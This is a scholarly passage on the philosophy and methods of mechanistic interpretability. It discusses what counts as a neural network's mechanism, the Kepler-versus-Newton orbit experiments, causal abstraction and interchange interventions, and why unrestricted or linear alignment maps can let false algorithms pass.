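| Deep Patient | Predicts 78 medical conditions from health records | Partial: some inputs reflect known risks, others may reflect doctors' habits |
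| Face classifier | Guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Very weak: it also relies on grooming and the style of the photograph |

Deep Patient was surprisingly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of illness. For other diseases, the network's predictions may partly reflect doctors' decisions to order tests. The face classifier, given five photographs of each man, picked out the gay man from a pair 91 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation, but the classifier may have relied partly on how people pose for a dating site, which hormones don't explain. Sullivan concludes that the three networks differ in how much they help people understand what they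 model because the evidence linking each network to what it models differs.

### Whether an opaque network can explain anything

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, a paper from 2025, objects that a strong link isn't enough. He considers a network that forecasts the weather. One can write its forecast as an argument:

1. The temperature, pressure and so on have these values now.
2. The atmosphere behaves as the network's function says it does.
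3. So the weather tomorrow will be such and such.

The second premise isn't a known law, and it doesn't name a cause. An ordinary weather simulation is different, because its programmers put the equations of fluid flow into it. Beisbart says that to understand why a storm occurred, scientists need an explanation that they can state, have reason to accept and can use to work out what would have happened under different conditions. Excellent evidence that a network tracks real correlations would reduce the uncertainty about its link to the phenomenon, but scientists still wouldn't know whether the network contained an explanation.

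This objection seems right, and Sullivan's strongest example, the melanoma classifier, supports it, because most of the explanation there comes from dermatology. But an opaque system can still help explain something. Beisbart describes a study of climate change in which researchers used a random forest, a different kind of machine-learning system. They ran it once with the effect of human greenhouse gases included in its inputs and once without, and it reproduced the observed warming only when that effect was included. This result points to human greenhouse gases as a cause, and the researchers didn't have to look inside the system to get it. The inference requires that the system captures the real relationship and that no other cause changes along with the altered input. Researchers have to establish both from what they already know about the climate.

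Sullivan and Beisbart therefore describe two separate requirements. Interpretability can help meet Beisbart's by showing what the network computes, but it can't meet Sullivan's without evidence about the target phenomenon.

### Testing a network for Newton's law

Planetary motion is a good test, because physicists already know the explanation. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r:

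F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has made the same step. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each next position in ten million solar systems simulated with Newton's laws. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predicted and true positions match exactly.

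They then trained the network a little further on a new task, which was to output the force on a planet. If it already relied on Newtonian quantities, a few examples should have been enough. For our own solar system they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the test with the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the network's answers followed. On five different samples of solar systems the search returned five different formulas. One was

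F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which makes no physical sense. Three of the five didn't contain the distance at all. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues got a similar result from a broader test. They created 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After further training on these tasks, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states. They conclude that it relies on piecemeal rules of thumb instead of one law.

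The experiment shows that a network can predict almost perfectly and still fail to generalise according to Newton's laws. It doesn't identify the mechanism behind the original predictions, because it measures what the network does after more training, not what it computes beforehand. The force test is also somewhat uneven. The force on a light planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path hardly does, so the orbits contain little information about that mass. The comparison system received the mass directly.

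### Two mechanisms for the same orbits

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the trouble to the way the first network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and every bin started training as an unrelated list of random numbers, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read true positions off the trained lists, they got an R² of 0.86, and that imprecision makes it hard for a network to compute distances and therefore forces.

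They trained new transformers on simpler simulated orbits and gave them the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's laws need only two. If positions are a short time Δt apart, and the units make the Sun's pull equal to 1/r², then approximately

next position = 2 × current − previous − Δt² × current / r³

A planet on a circle of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step of Δt = 0.2 ago and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The last term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

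A network limited to two positions encoded the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. A network given 100 positions encoded the force less well, with an R² of about 0.9, but it encoded the ellipse's dimensions and orientation with an R² of about 0.998. It seems to have fitted a curve to the past positions and continued it, as Kepler might have done. Its long-range predictions were also more accurate than the two-position network's, so selecting for accuracy would have favored the network without a precise encoding of the force.

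These figures come from linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the activations, so they don't show that the network uses that quantity. The hypothesis that one network is Newtonian and the other Keplerian is well supported, but interventions are still needed to confirm it.

### From a mechanism in a network to a claim about the world

Both kinds of network learned from the same simulated planets, governed by the same law, but they differed in how much of the past they could use. A mechanism found in a network therefore depends on the network's design as well as on the world, so researchers can't infer what produced the data from the mechanism alone.

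If interventions confirmed that a network predicts orbits by fitting ellipses, and its predictions were accurate for new planets, that would be good evidence that the orbits are close to ellipses. Someone who didn't know this useful fact about planets could learn it this way, but they wouldn't learn why the orbits have that shape.

To find out why, researchers need cases where the possible explanations make different predictions. For example, a second heavy planet would pull the first one off its ellipse. Newton's law predicts by how much when the second planet's pull is included, but a rule that only continues ellipses does not. Researchers can decide between the two by observing real planets, but not by studying the network further.

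Prior knowledge also affects what researchers can find. Beisbart discusses a network by Lemos and colleagues (2023) that yielded Newton's law of gravitation from observations of the solar system. Its designers had built in forces between pairs of bodies and two of Newton's laws of motion, and Beisbart calls the result "explanation in, explanation out". The network still had to learn how the force depends on distance. Liu and colleagues could search for force because physicists had already defined it. Researchers in linguistics and psychology agree less about which quantities to look for, so a mechanism found in a language model is best treated as a hypothesis about people. Researchers can test it by checking whether it predicts children's errors, or speakers' judgements about sentences unlike those in the training text.

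## What a description of a mechanism must contain to explain

The statement that a network predicts orbits by fitting ellipses describes what the network computes, but not which parts of it do the fitting or how. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such a statement explains anything without those details, and the answer affects how much researchers must find out before they can claim an explanation.

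### Parts, activities and functions

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives one of the most cited accounts of mechanisms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. On this account, a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to an end condition. When one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. Organisation matters because the molecules would not arrive if the cells were far apart.

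On this view, a complete description of a mechanism has no gaps. If a diagram of the mechanism shows A → B → C, we must be able to name the activity that each arrow represents. The 1986 explanation of the symmetry network meets this requirement, but a list of the hidden units that are on for each row would omit the first arrow, from the inputs to the hidden units.

In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan argues that scientists can explain an ability by identifying a mathematical function that the system computes, even if they don't know the system's parts. For example, people can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness. A network in the brainstem seems to make this possible by adding up the signals that move the eyes. After signals of 10 degrees right, 4 left and 3 right, the total is 9 degrees right, and the eyes stay there.

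Only the state of that network as a whole stands for the eyes' position, not the state of any single cell or group of cells in it. The philosopher David Kaplan had proposed that a model explains only to the extent that its variables correspond to identifiable parts of the mechanism. Egan objects that this requirement would rule out the running total as an explanation, along with much other promising work on the brain.

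Egan argues that naming the function a system computes does more than describe its behaviour, unlike describing the planets' orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did. The planets don't compute ellipses, but the claim about the brainstem is that it really does compute a total. Egan adds that naming a function lets us speak of mistakes. When one weight in the symmetry network has the wrong sign, the network still does all its arithmetic correctly, and it makes a mistake only relative to the function it is supposed to compute.

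I think Egan is right that naming a function can explain why a system succeeds at a task. But knowing the function isn't enough to predict what the symmetry network would do after someone altered a weight. It is also easy to name the wrong function. In the grammar test that Kodner and colleagues criticised, "agree with the subject" and "agree with the leftmost noun" gave the same answer for every item. Egan accepts that a full explanation also needs the mechanism, so the dispute is mostly about whether the function alone partly explains the system or only describes it.

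The dispute also narrows if a "part" of a network can be a pattern spread over a whole layer. Researchers can set the value of such a pattern and check whether later steps respond as the explanation predicts. This test is stricter than checking only that the network computes the function in some way, and a relation called causal abstraction defines the requirement exactly.

### Marr's three levels

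The vision scientist David Marr separated these questions into three levels. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* gives his example of a cash register:

| Level | Question | Cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | Addition, with rules such as "adding zero changes nothing" |
| Algorithmic | By what steps, and on what representations? | Add the last digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9 |
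| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Wires and transistors |

To add 27 and 35, a cash register adds 7 and 5, puts down 2 and carries 1, then adds 2, 3 and 1 to get 6, giving 62. Another machine could reach 62 by counting up from 27, and either machine could use cogs instead of transistors, so knowing that a machine adds isn't enough to know how it does so. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the general point that a theory at one level can have several realisations at the level below.

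Egan's functions belong to the top level. For a trained network, people know the bottom level almost completely, because they have the weights and the hardware. But they usually don't know the algorithm, which is the middle level.

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, explains why finding a suggestive part does not fill in that level. Suppose scientists found a "grandmother cell", which fires only when a person sees their grandmother. They would know that it exists, but not why the brain needs it or how the brain builds it from the responses of other cells. Marr thought that scientists who really had the answers could program them on a computer. Finding a grandmother feature in a language model, or even listing a million such features, would leave the same questions open.

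### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four requirements

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi turned this tradition into a definition of mechanistic interpretability. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they require an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable:

| Requirement | Meaning | A statement that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network alone, without the software around it | The chatbot knew the date because it searched the web |
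| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist | The pen fell because the aether pushed it |
| Causal-mechanistic | It traces the steps from cause to effect without gaps | Ice cream sales are high because there are more shark attacks |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out wrong | The network gave whatever answer suited its training |

The first requirement excludes many of the AI systems people now use. A language model by itself only gives probabilities for the next token, but an AI agent built on one may also run code, search the web and exchange messages with other agents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining the network may not be enough to explain such a system.

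The ontic requirement is the hardest to check, because nobody can tell by looking at a network whether a feature is real. One answer is that a network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour, which are the learned internal structures that lead from input to output. On this view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at each layer, so matching the network's outputs is not enough.

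One argument that these structures are real draws twice on the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that successful theories must be roughly true because their success would otherwise be a miracle. First, a network that predicts new cases well probably contains something that corresponds to the world. Second, a human explanation that predicts the network's activations layer by layer, and passes intervention tests, probably corresponds to what the network does.

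The first application looks weak because, in the experiments on planets, Liu and colleagues got good predictions from networks that encoded different things, so good predictions did not reveal which structure a network had. The second application is more convincing because it relies on checks inside the network, but it is less convincing the more other explanations would pass the same checks.

### Whether there is one right explanation

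Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the implicit explanation is unique. Williams and colleagues reject the related assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and a component treated as simple at one level has its own mechanism at the next. A nerve cell's firing, for instance, depends on channels that open and close. Williams and colleagues think a decomposition of a network should be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best decomposition for controlling a network's outputs may differ from the best one for detecting deception.

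The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also believe that the best explanation depends on what its users already know and want to do with it. They cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision".

An account of a cell and an account of its molecules can both be true, but pluralism about levels does not reconcile two accounts that require different intermediate values in the same place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite a case in which two teams studied networks trained on the same mathematical task and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other, although both explanations had seemed valid.

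To choose between rivals, the same paper proposes a list of "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They include accuracy, simplicity, success on data that nobody had when they devised the explanation, and the ability to account for several behaviours at once. Another, which comes from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers

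log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. Adding "except for the row 1 1 0 0 1 1" to the explanation of the symmetry network makes it both longer and wrong. The features from a sparse autoencoder are easier to vary, because some of them hardly affect the network's output and researchers can always add more.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that work on circuits tends to neglect unification, since researchers usually study one circuit at a time and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. They are more hopeful about "compact proofs", which use an explanation to help prove how well a network performs. Without an explanation, proving that the symmetry network works requires running all 64 rows. Knowing that mirrored weights cancel reduces this to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cases, because only the difference within each of the three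 pairs matters, and each difference is −1, 0 or 1. For rows of twenty digits, the number of cases would fall from 1,048,576 to 59,049. This makes simplicity measurable, but in 2025 nobody knew how to get informative guarantees from compact proofs for much larger networks.

### The conjecture that people can understand networks

These standards help only if people can understand the explanations. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore state a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a network that has learned to generalise, within some limit on complexity. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for the conjecture, and they leave the limit for others to define.

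A network that has memorised random answers may have no short description. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to label 64 rows "yes" or "no", and fewer than one in a thousand of these labellings has a description of under 54 binary digits. Most of the others have no description much shorter than the full list of 64 answers. When a network generalises, that is some evidence that a shorter description exists. The family-tree network from 1986 completed four facts left out of its training, which it could hardly have done without using some regularity in the other hundred. In a few small networks, researchers have also found the learned algorithm and checked it step by step.

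But people may not understand a short description. A compressed file, for example, is shorter than the original but harder to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if a network relies on it but nobody could ever translate it into human terms. They hope to rule out such concepts by analogy with computers, which can all imitate one another given enough time and memory. This doesn't convince me, because the person with the calculator can imitate the symmetry network perfectly without understanding it.

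Nobody can test the conjecture properly yet. A failure to find an explanation would not refute it, because the conjecture is about what people could explain with unlimited time and better tools. Successes with small networks are only weak evidence about large ones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that if even the weak form is false, researchers should consider working on something else. That seems too pessimistic to me. Researchers could still explain the behaviours that don't depend on alien concepts and name some of the functions a network computes. But they would lose the ability to rule out harmful behaviour, because an explanation of 95 per cent of a network's behaviour can't show that the rest is harmless.

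### Lillicrap and Kording's alternative

Lillicrap and Kording give a compact account of a neural network in terms of its architecture, its objective (the loss that training reduces) and its learning rule. This account would be possible even if the trained weights had no compact description. They suggest the same for brains, and recommend that neuroscientists pay more attention to learning and development.

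*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of networks that process images, notes that what such a network learns depends partly on its training data, which are far from compact. It asks whether a description of vision must therefore include all of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. It also suggests that shorter descriptions of the trained weights may exist, since only certain sets of weights perform well and these may share some essential properties.

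Requiring an explanation to be compact would be a reason to give up on the trained network only if the explanation had to cover the whole network at once. Machamer and his co-authors describe mechanisms for particular phenomena, such as the signal between two nerve cells, and never offer one for the whole brain. Similarly, explaining how a network makes verbs agree with their subjects doesn't require compressing a hundred billion weights. How training produces that mechanism is a separate question, which Simon and colleagues hope a theory of learning will answer.

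### From a pattern to a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how noticing a pattern in a network differs from knowing a mechanism. It draws on neuroscience, where researchers had to learn many of the same distinctions. An invented finding about verb agreement illustrates the paper's principles.

Suppose researchers study a language model as it completes sentences such as "The key to the cabinets ...". They find a direction along which the activations just before the verb are high for plural subjects and low for singular ones. A simple probe that reads this direction gets the number right for 98 of 100 new sentences. This shows that information about number is present, at least for this probe and these sentences, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, Hu and colleagues note that in human vision, scientists can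 read an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it.

The researchers should also treat the direction itself as a hypothesis. A single unit may encode all the information about number, or the direction may be part of a larger pattern. If the probe still succeeds after they exclude the unit that responds most strongly to number, the information doesn't depend on that unit alone.

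Next they change the direction's value from singular to plural and leave everything else unchanged. The network switches from "is" to "are" in 90 of 100 sentences, while random changes of the same size have this effect in only 3. They can therefore conclude that the network's choice of verb depends on the direction. If the verb had not changed, they could not have concluded that the direction was unused, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a change. Brains can also compensate. Zebra finches stop singing properly when scientists briefly silence a certain brain region, but recover after permanent damage to it.

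A causal effect still leaves the direction's role unclear. It might carry the number of the subject, the number of the leftmost noun, or a general tendency towards plural words. The researchers need sentences for which these accounts make different predictions, such as "For the editors, the book ...". If the value along the direction is low here, it follows the singular subject, "book", and not "editors". They should also check that raising the value turns "was" into "were" but not into "is". If both tests succeed on many sentences, the researchers can say that the direction carries the subject's number.

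Researchers then have to connect this role to others. When they replace "key" with "keys", both the direction and the verb change. If they repeat the replacement but hold the direction at its old value, the verb still changes in 20 of 100 sentences, so there must be a second route from the noun to the verb. Hu and colleagues describe a similar discovery in mice. After scientists briefly silenced the area that prepares a movement in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but it did not recover in time when they silenced the area in both halves, so each half could evidently restore the other.

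Once the researchers have traced both routes, they can describe part of a mechanism in Machamer and his co-authors' sense. The description is still incomplete at the start, because nobody has explained how the network identifies which noun is the subject.

The last step is to test what stays the same under other conditions, such as longer sentences, other languages, further training or a larger network. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that an algorithm can persist while the components that carry it out change. If that happened here, the researchers should explain the behavior by the algorithm and drop the claim about particular components. If the direction stopped following the subject in long sentences, they would have to limit their claim to short ones or reconsider whether the direction was the right thing to study. For this reason, Hu and colleagues present their principles as a cycle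 that researchers may enter at any point, and warn against using them as a fixed checklist.

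## Formal tests of whether a network implements an algorithm

Suppose a network always adds three numbers a, b and c correctly. It might store a + b and then add c, or it might store b + c and then add a. Both algorithms give the same answer for every input, so testing the network on more sums can't show which one it uses. Researchers can find out by changing the stored value.

### Swapping a stored value

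Researchers test whether a network implements an algorithm with a form of patching called an interchange intervention. They record the value of some part of the network on a source input and insert it into the network's run on a base input. They then make the corresponding swap in the proposed algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

If the base input is (1, 2, 3), the normal answer is 6. Suppose the source input is (4, 5, 7). If the network stores a + b, the source gives 9, and the altered run ends in 9 + 3 = 12. If it stores b + c, the source gives 12, and the altered run ends in 1 + 12 = 13. Using (4, 5, 6) as the source would not distinguish the two algorithms, because both give 12.

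Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the altered network gives the same answer as the altered algorithm. A network that matched the algorithm on 930 of 1,000 pairs would score 93 per cent. On a yes-or-no task, guessing can give a score of about 50 per cent, so 60 per cent would be weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

### The definition of causal abstraction

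These swaps test for a relation called causal abstraction. To define it, researchers write the algorithm as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, a paper from 2021, treats a network in the same way, with its units as the variables. An alignment map then translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The relation holds if

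τ(Run(L after change i)) = Run(H after change ω(i))

for every permitted change i. Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ is the alignment map, and ω(i) is the change to the algorithm that matches i. In words, changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then changing the algorithm.

Suppose the adding network has two hidden units, one holding a + b and the other holding c, and outputs their sum. The alignment map pairs the first unit with a variable s. On the base input (1, 2, 3), both units hold 3. If we set the first unit to 9 and then translate, we get s = 9 and the answer 12. If we translate first, we get s = 3, and setting s to 9 in the algorithm again gives 12.

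The strictest version of the definition permits any change to a variable, but researchers usually permit only values that some input would produce, as in the swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends this to chains of swaps, in which the recorded value comes from a run that was itself altered. The match is rarely exact for large language models, and Millière and Buckner describe interpretability research on them as a search for approximate abstractions.

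The definition of causal abstraction does not require the algorithm to be simpler than the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. Causal abstraction therefore tests whether an explanation is true, and researchers have to judge separately whether it is simple enough to be useful.

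Trained networks seldom keep a variable in a single unit. Suppose the two hidden units instead hold u = a + b + c and v = a + b − c. Then a + b = (u + v)/2 and c = (u − v)/2. The base gives u = 6 and v = 0, and the source (4, 5, 7) gives u = 16 and v = 2. We take a + b = 9 from the source, keep c = 3 from the base, and convert back to u and v, which gives u = 12 and v = 6. The network outputs u, which is now 12, as the first algorithm predicts.

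Nobody could find such combinations by hand in a network with thousands of units. Distributed alignment search therefore trains the alignment map so that swaps in the network give the predicted answers as often as possible. The map has to be reversible because the altered values must go back into the network. After training, researchers measure the score on new pairs.

Two algorithms can pass the test in the same layer. If a layer still holds a, b and c separately, we can translate these into (a + b, b, c), swap the first value and get 12. We can also translate them into (a, b, b + c), swap the last value and get 13. Both results are correct, because the rest of the network adds up whatever it receives, but neither shows which sum the network forms first. Tiny networks trained on the logical function XOR also have many rival explanations of this kind.

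### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a brain or a machine to carry out a particular computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) answers that the computation must be a causal abstraction of the system, though the system's variables may first need a reversible translation. They call this principle "No Computation without Abstraction".

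Their main example is a task that David Premack introduced in 1983. A person or animal sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. For two squares and two smiling faces, the answer is "yes" because both pairs match. The answer is also "yes" for a square with a circle and a smile with a frown, because neither pair matches. One algorithm for this task checks whether each pair matches, then checks whether the two results are the same. In an earlier study, Geiger and others found that this algorithm fits a trained network, but only after they rotated the values in a hidden layer. No set of individual units matched the algorithm's variables.

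The account also covers what the parts of a system represent. Geiger and colleagues require three things before they say that a variable represents "these two faces have the same expression":

- it carries information about whether the expressions match;
- the system uses this information to do the task;
- it can be wrong.

A probe tests only the first requirement, but an intervention can test the other two. For example, if both faces are smiling and researchers set the variable to "different", the final answer should be wrong.

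This account has odd consequences for some systems. A circuit could calculate the final answer from all four objects in one step and also record whether the first pair matches, but never use this record. We can use the record and the answer to calculate whether the second pair matches, because "yes" means that either both pairs match or neither does. This gives a translation under which the circuit carries out the algorithm that compares each pair separately. The corresponding changes to the circuit are complicated, because changing the algorithm's result for the first pair means replacing the rule by which the circuit calculates its answer.

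Many people would deny that this circuit makes two comparisons. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this, but they are inclined to count the circuit as an implementation if the aim is only to explain one precisely defined behaviour. They think the doubt comes from wanting to know what the system would do in new situations.

### Why an unrestricted map lets every algorithm pass

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test excludes almost nothing if the alignment map can be as complicated as we like. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that:

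1. the possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one, as texts can;
2. no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
3. in every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it;
4. the algorithm's steps fit into the network in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer;
5. the network gives the right answers.

The proof works because the map itself can compute b + c. Suppose the adding network scrambles a, b and c in some layer without losing any information. The map can send the activations for (1, 2, 3) to slots that hold b + c = 5 in one and everything else about the input in the others. When a researcher swaps in 12 from the source, the slots hold a combination that no real input produces. The reversed map can send this combination to any activations, including some that lead to the answer 13. The third condition guarantees that such activations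 exist, and there are always enough of them for every combination that a swap can create. The algorithm that stores b + c therefore passes the test whether or not the network ever adds b to c.

The second condition is essential because an algorithm can fail under every possible map if the network discards information. In the version of the network whose hidden units hold only a + b and c, the bases (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both put a 3 in each unit, so any swap in that layer must give the same answer for both. The algorithm that stores b + c predicts 13 for one and 14 for the other, so no map can make it fit. Transformers seem to discard very little. Sutter and colleagues proved that, rounding aside, a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all its inputs distinct.

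### Alignments with untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different kinds. The simplest left the units unchanged. Linear maps could form weighted sums of units, like u and v above, and non-linear maps were small reversible neural networks.

They first used Premack's task, with lists of four numbers as the objects and a network with three hidden layers of 16 units that was more than 99 per cent accurate. With linear maps, the algorithm that makes two comparisons fitted the early layers, but its score dropped substantially in the third. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. From the linear result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the network makes its comparisons early and then no longer keeps them in a usable form. Non-linear maps also scored over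 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights.

One algorithm, which stores an exact copy of the first object, did not pass. Its score stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it, since the network's activations seem to contain the information.

The second task was more realistic. Given "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", a language model should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Swapping in the variable's value from a source sentence in which the first person gives should change the answer to "Ben".

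Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Only the two larger networks learned the task, but with non-linear maps the algorithm fitted untrained networks of all four sizes perfectly. The largest network started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map got near-perfect scores at every stage, including before training.

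An untrained network can't have learned to track who gives what to whom. What it does is preserve the words of the sentence in scrambled form, and the map, after training on a million swaps, works out the rest. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the test with names that the map had not met in training, the untrained network failed:

| Pythia with 410 million weights | Score with familiar names | Score with new names |
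|---|---|---|
| Trained network, non-linear map | Near perfect | Perfect |
| Trained network, linear map | Near perfect | Fairly high |
| Untrained network, non-linear map | Near perfect | Low |

Even with familiar names, when the researchers repeated the experiment on five versions of the network that started from different random weights, they could not find a good map for one of them.

### The rock that runs every program

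The result resembles an older argument about minds. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that simple accounts of computation make it trivial for an object to run a program. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If we label the first "step 1" of a chess program, the second "step 2" and so on, the rock has apparently run the program. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a real implementation needs separate parts for the program's variables, and these parts must affect one another as the program requires.

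Causal abstraction includes both of Chalmers's requirements, yet every algorithm still passes when the map is unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues therefore consider the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. It is narrower in one respect, because it applies only to networks that solve the task, which excludes objects such as rocks. The theorem casts doubt only on claims about how a network solves the task, not on claims about what it achieves.

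Geiger and colleagues also see a benefit in the proof, which shows how to steer a network using an algorithm's variables. On many accounts of causal explanation, a good explanation provides that sort of control. But steering the network this way requires the map as well as the algorithm, and a map that has to recognise every input separately is about as long as a list of everything the network does. The length of an explanation should include its map, which makes these explanations too long to have any advantage over the weights.

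### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which many researchers accept, networks store information along directions in their activations, so rotations or weighted sums should be enough to find any variable the network uses. Sutter and colleagues' results give this some support. As the largest Pythia network learned the task with names, scores with linear maps rose roughly in step with its performance, while scores with the most complex map were high throughout.

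Restricting the map to linear functions hides any variable that a network stores in another way. For instance, small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols record a symbol's identity in the direction of the activation and its place in the sequence in the activation's size, and a linear map can't separate the two. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because strict limits on the map may miss real variables while loose ones let false algorithms pass, and they found no principled way to choose. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, so the restriction may hide little in practice.

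A more serious problem is that linear maps can also let false algorithms pass. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a hypothetical unit added to a language model. The unit records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Let g be its value, −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let n be a value elsewhere in the same layer. A negative n makes the next verb singular, and a positive n makes it plural.

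For "the man", suppose g = −1 and n = −1. A linear map can translate these into g and q = n − 2g, which gives q = 1. If we swap in g = 1 from "the woman" and keep q = 1, translating back gives n = q + 2g = 3, so the network writes "are" instead of "is". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, but only the map connects the two.

Sutter and colleagues call such a false variable a parasite feature, and they found examples in real networks. In a version of Pythia with a billion weights, a linear map made the gender of the subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. No linguist would believe that result, but their other example, addition in a version of the language model Llama with eight billion weights, might well have misled a researcher. In 38 + 45 = 83, the last digits add to 13, so a person carries a 1. If the network stores the carry, swapping in "no carry" from 21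 + 14 should change its answer to 73.

Earlier researchers had used rotations to look for a carry variable and failed to find one. A slightly more flexible linear map found one, and swaps changed the tens digit as predicted on sums not used to train the map. Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two directions that the map used. The network still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent normally. Deleting random pairs of directions left accuracy at about 99.1 per cent. The two directions can evidently change the answer, but the network's ability to add hardly depends on them.

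This check shows that a high score with a linear map is not enough evidence that a network implements an algorithm. Researchers should also delete what they have found and see whether the network's ordinary performance suffers. Deletion is not conclusive, because networks sometimes compensate for it, and the network might still have a carry variable in another form.

### Demanding generalisation

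Another reply is that if a network really implements an algorithm, the algorithm should still fit in cases not used to find the map. The test with new names supports this, because it separated the trained network from the untrained one when the original score could not. A map that has only memorised how to treat certain names contains no information about new ones.

Geiger and colleagues point out that explaining behavior by a general algorithm implies predictions about new inputs. Suppose a child succeeds at Premack's task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results. We should then expect the child to succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, the explanation was too general. Similarly, if a language model uses a general algorithm for comparing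 numbers to judge whether a price lies between two others, it should do equally well with Canadian dollars and Turkish lira. Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models behave on tasks changed in this way.

Generalisation is the better of the two replies because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance how networks store information. But how well it works depends on which new cases researchers try. The false carry variable worked on new sums, so ordinary new examples would not have exposed it. A false variable of that kind can generalise because the two directions it uses are present for every sum.

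### Compact proofs

Compact proofs use an explanation to help prove how well a network performs, and they need no alignment map. Gross and colleagues (2024) turned explanations into such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A program called a verifier uses the explanation and the network's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. An explanation scores well if the verifier needs little computation and this minimum is close to the true accuracy.

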